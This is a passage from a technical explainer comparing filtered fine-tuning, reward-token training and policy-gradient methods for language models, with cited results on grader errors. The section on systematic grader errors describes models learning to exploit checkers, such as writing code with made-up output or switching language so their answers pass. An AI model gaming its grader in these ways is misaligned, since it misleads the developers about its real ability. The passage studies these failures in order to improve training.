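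| Test | Flawed, according to Qwen3-32B | Flawed, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 4 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 45.7% | 10 of 20 |

Ding and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed solutions stayed at about 30%. Blind guesses should have become rarer, as they do in the four-option example. One explanation is that many flawed solutions reach the right answer about as reliably as sound ones. Another is that the model kept moving on to harder problems, where flaws are more common.

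The types of flaw support the first explanation. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws in correct solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on final answers alone. The most common type was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$ (34 cases). In 21 cases the model stated a general rule after checking a few examples, and in 18 it made an unproven assumption, for instance that the largest possible triangle is equilateral. An examiner would deduct marks for these steps, but many would lead to correct answers again on similar problems. Only 22 flaws were numerical coincidences like the cancelled sixes. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a study of olympiad problems, found that proof by example and trial and error were more common in solutions that included a final answer.

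Another 21 cases were what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it. To find out where such results come from, they made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the test, these included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, while 64 different numbers chosen at random would cover only 6.4% of the possible AIME answers. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some of the answers, although the evidence is only a correlation. Unlike a lucky guess, a memorised answer passes every time on that prompt, so a filter would select it like a real skill, even though it does not help with other problems.

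Stronger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 deliberately difficult questions, for which all of their own model's correct answers had relied on flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

Flaws become more common as problems get harder. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions by several 2024 models on three tests of increasing difficulty, and the share with flaws was higher on each harder test. Drawing up to 256 samples and choosing the best with a reward model did not remove the problem. Mang and colleagues found that as they drew more samples, the share of AIME problems with at least one correct answer kept rising, but the share with at least one sound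 solution levelled off at about 64 samples. Extra sampling is the most direct remedy for low return coverage, but it can only help so much because past some point the additional successes are mostly flawed.

### Training on flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues tested the effect on training by having a second model look for flaws in solutions with correct answers, and lowering the reward when it found one. Wrong answers earned −1 and sound solutions 1. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 when flawed solutions earned the full reward of 1, and 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 when they earned 1/3, 0 and −1/3. When flawed solutions earned 0, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 54.8 on six tests of mathematics, code and science, compared with 51.0 for ordinary training. The flawed share of its correct answers fell from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on multiple-choice questions.

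Flawed solutions were useful early in training. When Ding and colleagues treated them as failures from the start, the model improved more slowly at first. Giving flawed solutions a reward of 0, with 1 for sound solutions and −1 for wrong ones, avoids this because policy gradients compare each response's reward with the average for its group. In a group with two sound, two flawed and four wrong responses, the average is −0.25, so the flawed ones are above average and become more likely. With four sound, two flawed and two wrong, the average is 0.25 and the flawed ones become less likely. The model therefore learns from flawed solutions until it produces enough sound ones.

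A filter can keep or drop a flawed solution, but cannot use it as a negative example. Dropping every flawed solution would also remove hard prompts that have no sound solution yet. A filter could imitate Ding and colleagues' method by keeping flawed solutions only for those prompts, though their experiments do not test this. In their study of false positives, Wang and colleagues argue that flawed solutions in self-training data mainly teach a model the answers instead of how to solve the problems. The results on miracle steps make this plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not train a model to test it.

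### Random grader errors

When a grader scores the same text inconsistently, a response's reward depends partly on chance. Suppose response A always scores 0.7, while response B scores 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, averaging 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 always discards A, the better response, and keeps B a third of the time. Russo's filter favoured volatile actions for the same reason when its threshold was too high. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would keep A every time, but B would still pass a third of the time.

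For pass-or-fail grading, let $\rho_+$ be the chance that a wrong response passes and $\rho_-$ the chance that a right one fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, write the average reward as

$$\rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A policy gradient method that subtracts the group's average reward cancels the first term. Random errors therefore shrink the learning signal by a factor of $J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$, and both kinds of error count equally. If $J$ is positive, the signal still points in the right direction.

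A filter multiplies the ratio of right to wrong responses by $(1-\rho_-)/\rho_+$, so false positives matter far more than false negatives. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are right. A strict grader that rejects 40% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones keeps 6 responses on average, all of them right. A lenient grader that accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones keeps 46 on average, of which only 10 are right. $J$ is 0.6 for both graders, so the average policy-gradient signal is equally strong (before any division by the standard deviation).

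In practice, false positives are also somewhat worse for policy gradients. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Rad and colleagues (2026) on code generation, with random errors and $J=0.3$. Training reached a score of 20.8 with an accurate grader, 16.0 with mostly false negatives, and 14.6 with mostly false positives.

Policy gradients can tolerate a lot of random error. In another experiment from the survey, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. If a filter had used these rewards at the start, about 93% of the examples it kept would have been wrong. Right answers would still have passed more often than wrong ones (60% versus 40%), so ideal filtering would slowly improve the model, but a real model would have to learn from those mostly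 wrong examples. Policy gradients can also fail, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

### Systematic grader errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a grader's error random if it depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the response contains. An example of a systematic error comes from a mathematics checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. The checker accepts such answers every time, so a filter that relies on it cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

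Consider a grader that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the samples is right, the share of right answers among those it keeps is

$$\frac{p}{p+0.05\,(1-p)}$$

Whether the errors are random or systematic first matters in the second round. If they are random, each new wrong response again has only a 5% chance of passing, but if they are systematic, the wrong responses that the model learned to write in the first round all pass again.

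| Right before filtering | Right after one round | Right after two rounds, random errors | Right after two rounds, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 17% |

The same grader is good enough for easy prompts but nearly useless for hard ones. At a success rate of 1%, five out of six kept responses are wrong. If the grader's errors are systematic, further rounds of filtering and training do not help.

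Real graders make very different kinds of mistakes. The table uses rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey to calculate how clean the filtered data would be if 10% of the samples were right. The rates for the AceMath reward model come from tests with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so AceMath may do worse on a model's own mistakes.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Right answers among those kept |
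|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| Language model as judge (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% | 22% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 77% |

AceMath rejects more than twice as many right answers as the language model judge, but it would produce much cleaner training data. A strict grader is therefore usually better for a developer who can draw more samples. For code, graders tend to be too lenient. The original tests of the programming benchmark MBPP accepted 15.3% of samples that a more thorough set rejected, although only about half of those samples were wrong on inspection.

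False negatives mainly reduce the amount of data a filter keeps, but the loss is uneven across problems. One judge in the survey, which worked without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. A filter using that judge would discard many of the correct responses to hard prompts, where they are already scarce and most needed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to recover some of them with little compute, by having a small language model review responses that a rule-based checker has rejected. In policy gradient training, the paper also uses these reviews to estimate the rate of false negatives and correct the updates for them. Gupta and Joshi report a resulting improvement of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the checker alone.

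Egashira and colleagues studied how systematic grading errors affect policy gradient training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and introduced errors into an otherwise perfect checker. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Randomly accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones mostly just slowed learning, as did systematically rejecting answers in a common format. When the checker rejected every English response, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

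Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One faulty grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost every response, so every advantage was close to zero and learning stalled. A filter would have stalled too, since it changes nothing when every response passes. Accepting only the upper or lower half of that range made the results worse, even though the grader then accepted fewer wrong answers, probably because it pushed the models towards over- or underestimating. A grader's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do.

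In another test, the checker accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off below its normal value. When the word was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the accepted behaviour is at the start of training and whether responses containing it are better or worse than average.

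The success-conditioning formula predicts similar trouble for a filter. Suppose 5% of a model's responses contain the fake code, which always passes, and the rest contain genuine arithmetic, which passes 20% of the time. After one round of filtering, 21% of responses would contain fake code, and after two rounds 57%, unless the arithmetic's pass rate rose quickly. Exploits would spread through the filtered data in this way whether or not the model intended to deceive the grader.

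### Repeated grading and agreement

Grading a response several times works well against random errors. In the train example, 67.5% of the responses that the person in a hurry approved were right. If the filter required three approvals and her mistakes were independent from one grading to the next, 88% would be right. The best response, D, would make up 47% of the data instead of 22.5%. But only 16% of responses would pass, down from 40%.

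Ding and colleagues used a version of this idea to prepare training data for their flaw detector. They had Qwen3-32B examine each solution three times and kept only the solutions where it placed the first error in the same location each time. Repetition does not help with systematic errors, because the grader makes the same mistake every time. Using different graders helps, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language models, acting as judges, made such similar mistakes that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

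Agreement across samples can expose guessing. Suppose a filter keeps a prompt only if at least six of eight responses are correct. A model that guesses among four options passes 0.4% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time passes 96% of the time. But the filter also discards prompts on which sound reasoning succeeds a quarter of the time, and these may be the most useful for training. It also would not catch memorised answers, which are consistent across samples.

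Some developers use the majority answer in place of an answer key. In one policy gradient experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of individual rewards were accurate. The rewards can be more accurate because a wrong answer usually differs from the majority answer, even when the majority is also wrong. Suppose 3 of 16 responses agree on a wrong answer, and the other 13 all give different wrong answers. The 13 correctly receive no reward, so 81% of the rewards are accurate, and a policy gradient makes those 13 answers less likely. But a filter keeps only the three wrong answers that agree. Agreement is therefore a much weaker substitute for an answer key in filtering than the 92% figure suggests.

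### Checking the reasoning

Agreement on the final answer and repeated grading of it cannot catch an invalid step that leads to the right result, so the grader has to read the reasoning. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical and flag harmless details such as unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions on their test, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. After they trained it to locate errors, it caught 91.4%, and 87.5% of its flags were correct.

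An overcritical checker may work well for filtering. Suppose these rates still apply to 100 correct answers, 30 of which have flawed solutions. The trained checker leaves about 66 sound solutions and 3 flawed ones (4% flawed), while the overcritical checker leaves about 57 sound solutions and fewer than one flawed one (1%). When a filter wrongly rejects a sound solution, it only has to draw another sample, though the model may also learn to simplify its fractions. A policy gradient with the penalty may make the wrongly rejected solution less likely. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Ding and colleagues, the more balanced checker gave better results and added less than 20% to the training time.

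Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a list of requirements for each problem, and a smaller model then scored each solution against the list from 0 to 10. Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those scored 0 had flawed reasoning, as did 17.6% of those scored 10. A filter that kept only perfect scores would therefore still let through some flawed solutions. Using the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning reduced miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the model wrote out more of its work. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, which could have favoured a model trained on its own criteria, but comparisons with human judgements found no such bias.

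A filter can also test whether the reasoning contributes to the answer. The one in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* scores reasoning by how much it raises the log probability of the right answer. Reasoning that ends in a blind guess should score close to zero on average, and so should reasoning attached to a memorised answer, because the model already gives that answer a high probability without it. But reasoning that simply states the right answer scores well however the model arrived at it. In the paper's experiments, most of the benefit came from choosing the highest-scoring candidate, and little from rejecting those with negative scores.

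## Training with reward tokens

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model trained with reward tokens and prompted with the top token behaves exactly like a model trained only on top-scoring responses. Reward tokens therefore share the weaknesses of filtering. In practice the two methods can give different results, because a model trained with reward tokens also learns from low-scoring responses, may respond only weakly to the token, and can be asked for a reward that never appeared in its data.

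### Systems that use reward tokens

To train with reward tokens, developers score sampled responses and sort them by score into levels, such as pass and fail or five groups of equal size. They place a token for the level before each response and fine-tune the model on all the responses. When they want an answer, they supply the token for the highest level.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues used this procedure in *Quark* (2022) to make a language model less toxic and repetitive, running the cycle many times and adding new samples to the old ones. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied the idea during pretraining by marking pieces of the text as good or bad. This cut the model's rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten. *SteerLM* (2023) replaced the single reward with ratings for several qualities, such as humour and toxicity, which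 a user can set separately.

Newer systems put more information in the label. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use written comments. The model writes a response, a person or a second model comments on it, and the comment goes before the prompt as the feedback to expect. When using the model, the developer supplies the comment they want, such as that the code is correct, efficient and compact. In a second training stage, the model responds to prompts that include a desired comment, then trains on those responses with new comments. Luo and colleagues report that this matched or beat both filtered fine-tuning and GRPO in pilot experiments. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on comments may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

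Robotics developers label single steps. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. A second network predicts how long the robot still needs to finish the task. If an action leads to enough progress compared with that prediction, the developers add the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The model trains on all the data but always receives the positive label when it controls the robot. Practice on its own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour in espresso making and the harder laundry task. Some of that improvement may come from human operators, who stepped in to correct mistakes and whose corrections always got the positive label.

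### The same policy as a filter

A model that perfectly fits the labelled data follows the success-conditioning formula, where success means reaching the requested reward level. Filtering for only that level keeps exactly the responses labelled with its token, so a model trained on the filtered data has the same ideal policy. The table shows the result for the train question and the person in a hurry.

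| Response | Old probability | With the "approved" token | With the "rejected" token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "10:65" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B: "11:05" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| C: working, ending in 11:15 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.183 |
| D: working, ending in 11:05 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.017 |

The "approved" column is identical to the filtered policy from the earlier example. She approves 40% of responses, so mixing the last two columns in the ratio 40 to 60 recovers the original model's probabilities. A single token-trained network therefore contains the filtered policy, its opposite and the original model.

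### Learning from failures

Training with reward tokens keeps the 60% of samples that a filter on this model would discard. These samples could help the network learn features that good and bad responses share, or how they differ. But the network could also waste capacity on imitating mistakes that nobody will request.

The closest comparison of the two methods comes from offline control. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested Decision Transformer on tasks where the whole reward arrives at the end, as it does for a graded text. In the walking and running tasks, they moved each attempt's full return to its last step. Their filter kept the 10% of these attempts with the highest returns. In the robot-arm tasks, it kept the successful attempts, fewer than a fifth of the total. They also trained Decision Transformer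 on the filtered data.

| Method | Average score, nine walking and running datasets | Average success, two robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating everything | 38.7 | 45% |
| Filtered imitation | 78.2 | 89% |
| Decision Transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Decision Transformer, filtered data | 72.9 | 91% |

Filtered imitation scored higher than return-conditioned imitation on seven of the nine datasets and both arm tasks, and trained about three times faster. Omori and colleagues argue that when the reward comes only at the end, the return input only marks which attempts are good, so the two methods should learn similar policies. Most of filtered imitation's advantage came from the three datasets that mix attempts from many stages of an agent's training, where one might have expected the return label to help most.

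Filtered imitation used a smaller and simpler network, however, so the first comparison mixes the effect of the filter with that of the network. The last two rows of the table use the same type of network. There, removing the poor attempts lowered the score in walking and running and raised it for the robot arm, but the differences were smaller than or close to the variation between runs. This suggests that failures add little when enough successes remain. They probably matter more when successes are scarce, as in the Breakout experiment of Chen and colleagues, where filtering did badly.

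Results from newer robots are also mixed. Amin and colleagues compared their labels with a method that gives good actions more weight in imitation and poor ones little or none, which they describe as a kind of filtering. Both methods used the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. The weighted method reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than the labelled model. A third method, PPO, also fell well short of the labelled model. However, the comparison covered only one task, and PPO had to learn from old data, which it is poorly suited to.

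In *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the labelling method of Amin and colleagues on five simulated tasks for robot hands. The starting model succeeded in 69.5% of attempts. Filtering, which fine-tunes the model only on its successes, lowered this to 63.9%, while training with labels left it at 69.6%. The drop from filtering came entirely from one task, picking up tongs, where success fell from 62.7% to 22.7%. On the other four tasks, success averaged 74.2% with filtering and 72.7% with labels. With a second starting model, labels lowered average success from 80.7% to 76.8%.

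Zhan and colleagues propose using failures more narrowly. Their models predict both future video and the robot's movements. Failed attempts, labeled as failures, train only the video prediction, while successful attempts train both. One model improved from 64.5% to 81.2%, compared with 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also used video of failures, so the additional gain must come from the choice of examples, the labels or the way the robot used them.

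### When the token has little effect

A model that ignores its reward token reproduces the behaviour policy. Filtering avoids this problem because the fine-tuning data contains no failures to imitate. A model trained with reward tokens must learn to use them, but doing so lowers the loss only slightly. On average, knowing the reward token can reduce the loss on a response by at most the token's entropy, which is at most one bit if there are two reward levels. For the person in a hurry, the reduction is about 0.25 bits. Even a full bit is only a thousandth of a bit per token in a 1,000-token response. A network can therefore fit its training data almost perfectly and still make little use of the reward.

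Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, measured how much this can worsen a robot's performance. They trained a model on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 with mistakes and retries, labelled by whether the robot was making progress. A label in the prompt passes through a vision-language network before it reaches the separate network that produces movements. They also tried feeding the same labels directly into every layer of the movement network.

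| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Label in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Label in the movement network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Changing the label in the prompt had a limited effect on the predicted movements, and the effect was stronger when the label went into the movement network. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A language model has no separate movement network, and its reward token can influence every later token directly. The bottleneck that Wang and colleagues found may therefore not apply to language models, although the weak incentive still does.

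More reward levels do not necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues added a neutral level between positive and negative, success fell in both tasks, whichever way they supplied the label.

### Requests beyond the data

Filtering can only keep responses that exist, but with reward tokens a user can request any reward, including one that no response to the prompt ever reached. The formula then gives 0/0, and the model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

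Generalisation sometimes works. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer achieved higher returns when they requested higher ones, and that on the Atari game Seaquest it could exceed the best return in its data. Luo and colleagues hope for something similar with language feedback. One response might have received the comment "correct but redundant", and another "compact but full of typos". A model that has learned what both comments mean might write a correct and compact response on request, even though no response in its data was both. This would resemble the recombination of skills in the stitching experiments.

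Omori and colleagues list target returns that show how far results can differ from requests. The table converts these targets to the benchmark's scale, where an expert scores 100. The "medium" data come from a partly trained agent, the "replay" data come from that agent's earlier training, and the last dataset adds attempts by an expert.

| Task | Requested | Achieved, medium data | Achieved, replay data | Achieved, medium and expert data |
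|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111 | 73 | 72 | 111 |
| Walker | 109 | 73 | 65 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah | 51 | 43 | 39 | 94 |

For Hopper and Walker, the model reached the requested score only when the dataset included an expert agent. For HalfCheetah with expert data, it scored almost twice what was requested, probably because the request fell between the typical scores of the two agents in that dataset. In all three tasks, the result depended on the data as well as the request.

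The real-robot trials of Zhan and colleagues show the same dependence on return coverage. The trials covered 72 combinations of hand, object and position, each attempted ten times. In the 29 combinations where the robot had succeeded at least once before practice, two rounds of training raised its success rate from 51.0% to 71.7%. In the other 43, it never succeeded before or after those rounds, although guidance could steer it towards success whenever its progress stalled.

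### What a success token implies about hidden facts

Conditioning a model on success changes its implicit estimates of everything that affects success, including facts it cannot control. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain this error in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a DeepMind report on using sequence models as agents.

In Ortega and colleagues' main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trains on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew. When the model chooses, it opens each box half the time. In the records, opening a box always revealed the prize, so the model predicts a prize whichever box it opens, but it gets one only half the time. They call this a delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

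Requesting a goal causes the same error as requesting a return. The user chooses the target, so the choice carries no information about the world, but the model treats the target as something that happened. This also explains why a target is reliably achievable only if selecting the successes doesn't change how the environment appears to behave.

For a language model, the hidden fact might be how lenient the user is. Suppose a coding assistant can test its code before replying, and does so 20% of the time. Half of users are lenient and approve 90% of replies, tested or not. The other half are strict and approve 90% of tested replies but only 10% of untested ones. The best policy is to test every time, which gives a 90% approval rate. Under the original policy, users approve 58% of replies, and 78% of those approvals come from lenient users. When given an "approved" token, the model therefore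 behaves as if 78% of users were lenient, and tests its code only 31% of the time. If it could condition on approval while keeping the assumed share of strict users at half, it would test 45% of the time.

Filtering also gives 31%, because it selects the same replies. The approval rate still rises to 62%, as Russo's theorem requires, so the hidden fact limits the improvement but doesn't reverse it. The prize example turns out worse because the expert used information that the model lacks. A model avoids that problem if it trains on its own samples, but not if it imitates a better-informed teacher.

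Ortega and colleagues note that the error is small when the input reveals the relevant facts. If a model can read the whole question and a fixed program grades its answer, the token adds no evidence about the question or the grader. A real network may still learn a misleading association if developers sort responses to all prompts on one scale. With eight samples per prompt, an easy question that the model gets right 90% of the time yields about seven examples with the top token on average, while a hard one that it gets right 5% of the time yields fewer than one. The network might then associate the token with features of easy answers, such as short working.

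Sorting the responses to each prompt separately would remove this association. The advantage labels of Amin and colleagues have a similar effect because they compare an action's result with what the second network predicted for that situation, so an easy starting position doesn't improve the label. When the robot practises a task, the label combines the results of the next 50 time steps with a prediction of what follows, so later luck doesn't affect it. During pretraining, Amin and colleagues used the whole outcome for convenience, which makes the labels noisier.

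A model can also go wrong by treating its own earlier actions as evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, with an expert who picks the best one 60% of the time. A model that treated its own past choices as the expert's settled on a worse machine in two of the three runs they show. When it learned only from the payouts, it moved to the best machine in all three. In a conversation, a model can likewise treat its own false statement as evidence for repeating it. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own text would only confirm its biases. Grading the text weakens this objection, because the grader adds information from outside the model.

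Their remedy is to have an expert who knows the hidden facts show, at each step, what it would have done in the model's place. This requires access to the expert during training, and they leave the problem open for fixed datasets.

### Guidance

A developer can strengthen a token's effect when generating, without further training. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation. During training, the developer leaves out the token at random, 30% of the time in the work of Amin and colleagues, so that the model learns to act both with and without it. At the time of use, the program compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference:

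$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right)^{w}\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)^w$$

A weight $w$ of 0 gives the original policy and 1 gives the ordinary token policy. Higher weights favour actions with a high chance of success more strongly. For the person in a hurry, treating each complete response as one action, the results are:

| Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Probability of D | Approval rate |
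|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 58% |
| 2 | 2% | 46% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| 4 | under 1% | 34% | 7% | 58% | 76% |
| 10 | under 1% | 5% | under 1% | 95% | 88% |

A guidance weight of 3 has the same effect as a filter that requires three independent approvals, but it needs no extra samples or grading. Guidance therefore adds selection that isn't part of the training procedure. In text generation, it would normally be applied one token at a time, which only approximates this effect on whole responses.

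*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact guidance never makes a policy worse on average if the factor it amplifies rises with an action's true advantage. In the paper's simulated control experiments, performance improved as the guidance weight increased, up to a point, and then broke down.

With a reliable checker, guidance should make no difference, because $Q$ is 0 or 1 for each complete response and raising it to a power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues used a label of this type, positive for every action at least as good as average, and found that higher weights still improved performance, probably because the network had learned the label imperfectly. Guidance can partly compensate for a model that responds too weakly to its token. Suppose an action with an old probability of 0.20 should drop to zero,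 but the trained model still gives it 0.05 with the token. A weight of 2 cuts that to 0.0125 before rescaling.

Strong guidance can also push a model towards extremes that its data barely cover. Amin and colleagues found that high guidance weights could make the robot's movements too aggressive. They mainly used a stricter definition of "positive" instead, adding moderate weights of about 1.5 to 2.5 where useful. They usually counted about 40% of the robot's recent practice data as positive, but only about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow. Zhan and colleagues turn guidance on only when a network that estimates the robot's progress detects a stall.

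Guidance also amplifies grader errors. In the earlier example of fake code that always passes, the exploit initially makes up 5% of responses, and the pass token raises that share to 21%. A guidance weight of 2 would raise it to 57% without further training.

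## Filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients compared

When the model writes single responses and the grade is pass or fail, filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients start with the same step. They diverge once training reuses old samples, leaves out failures, weights prompts differently or makes many passes over the same data. In experiments, filtering came close to GRPO when the model trained on fresh samples in every iteration, but fell well behind when the model trained on one batch of samples from a hundred prompts.

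### The first step

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, changes the model in the direction that most increases its average reward. If $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of writing response $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward, that direction is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the update that next-token training on $y$ would make. With rewards of 0 and 1, failed responses add nothing to the sum. If $K$ of $M$ sampled responses pass, REINFORCE sums this term over the $K$ successes and divides by $M$, while fine-tuning on the successes divides the same sum by $K$. The two updates therefore have the same direction and differ only in size, which a change of learning rate can cancel. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats filtered fine-tuning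 as a special case of REINFORCE.

Failures become less likely even though neither method trains on them, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In the train example with the checker, suppose the model has one score for each of the four responses, and a higher score means a higher probability. The average step changes each score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-p)$, where $p=0.40$ is the overall success rate. The scores of the correct responses B and D rise by 0.18 and 0.06, and those of the wrong responses A and C fall by 0.16 and 0.08.

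Most policy gradient methods also subtract a baseline, such as the group's average reward, so that failures count as negative examples. Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the average step on fresh samples, because making the model's own samples more likely regardless of their quality has no effect on average. But it does make individual steps less noisy, and the differences can build up over many steps.

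The equivalence holds for one step on samples from the current model. That step changes the model slightly, so the samples no longer come from the current model. A policy gradient method soon replaces them with new samples, while filtered fine-tuning often continues for thousands of steps on the same set.

### Easy and hard prompts

With many prompts, the length of each prompt's step determines which prompts the model learns from most. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximise the average of $h(p)$ over the prompts, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm.

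Differentiating confirms each function:

- REINFORCE has an average step of $\nabla p$, so $h(p)=p$.
- Filtering that averages over the successes for each prompt has an average step of $\nabla p/p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$.
- GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for pass-or-fail grades. Its average step is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

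The results for filtering and GRPO assume many samples per prompt. With only $M$ samples, filtering has to skip prompts without a success, and $1/p$ becomes $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$. The table shows the weight each method gives to one extra percentage point of success at different current success rates. The columns for eight samples use Davis and Recht's exact formulas but omit the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator.

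| Current success rate | REINFORCE | Filtering, many samples | Filtering, 8 samples | GRPO, many samples | GRPO, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

Filtering of this kind favours hard prompts more strongly than GRPO does. GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts, so it also trains on the few remaining failures when the model already answers a prompt correctly almost every time.

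Progress can be slow even when the weight is high, because a low success rate $p$ is hard to change. If a single score controls whether the model answers correctly, the step in that score is the weight multiplied by $p(1-p)$. With eight samples, the step is 0.08 for filtering and 0.03 for GRPO at a success rate of 1%, and about 0.5 for both at 50%.

The preference for hard prompts disappears if developers pool all the successes and count each one equally. A prompt that the model solves 90% of the time then supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time, which restores the weights of REINFORCE. Keeping one success per prompt avoids this skew towards easy prompts and gives the same average weights as averaging over each prompt's successes.

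Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. With a single prompt they all define the same problem, and a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would maximise all of them. Real models cannot fit everything at once and training stops early, so the weights can still affect the outcome. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task. They also show how to construct an algorithm for other functions. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

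### Reusing old samples

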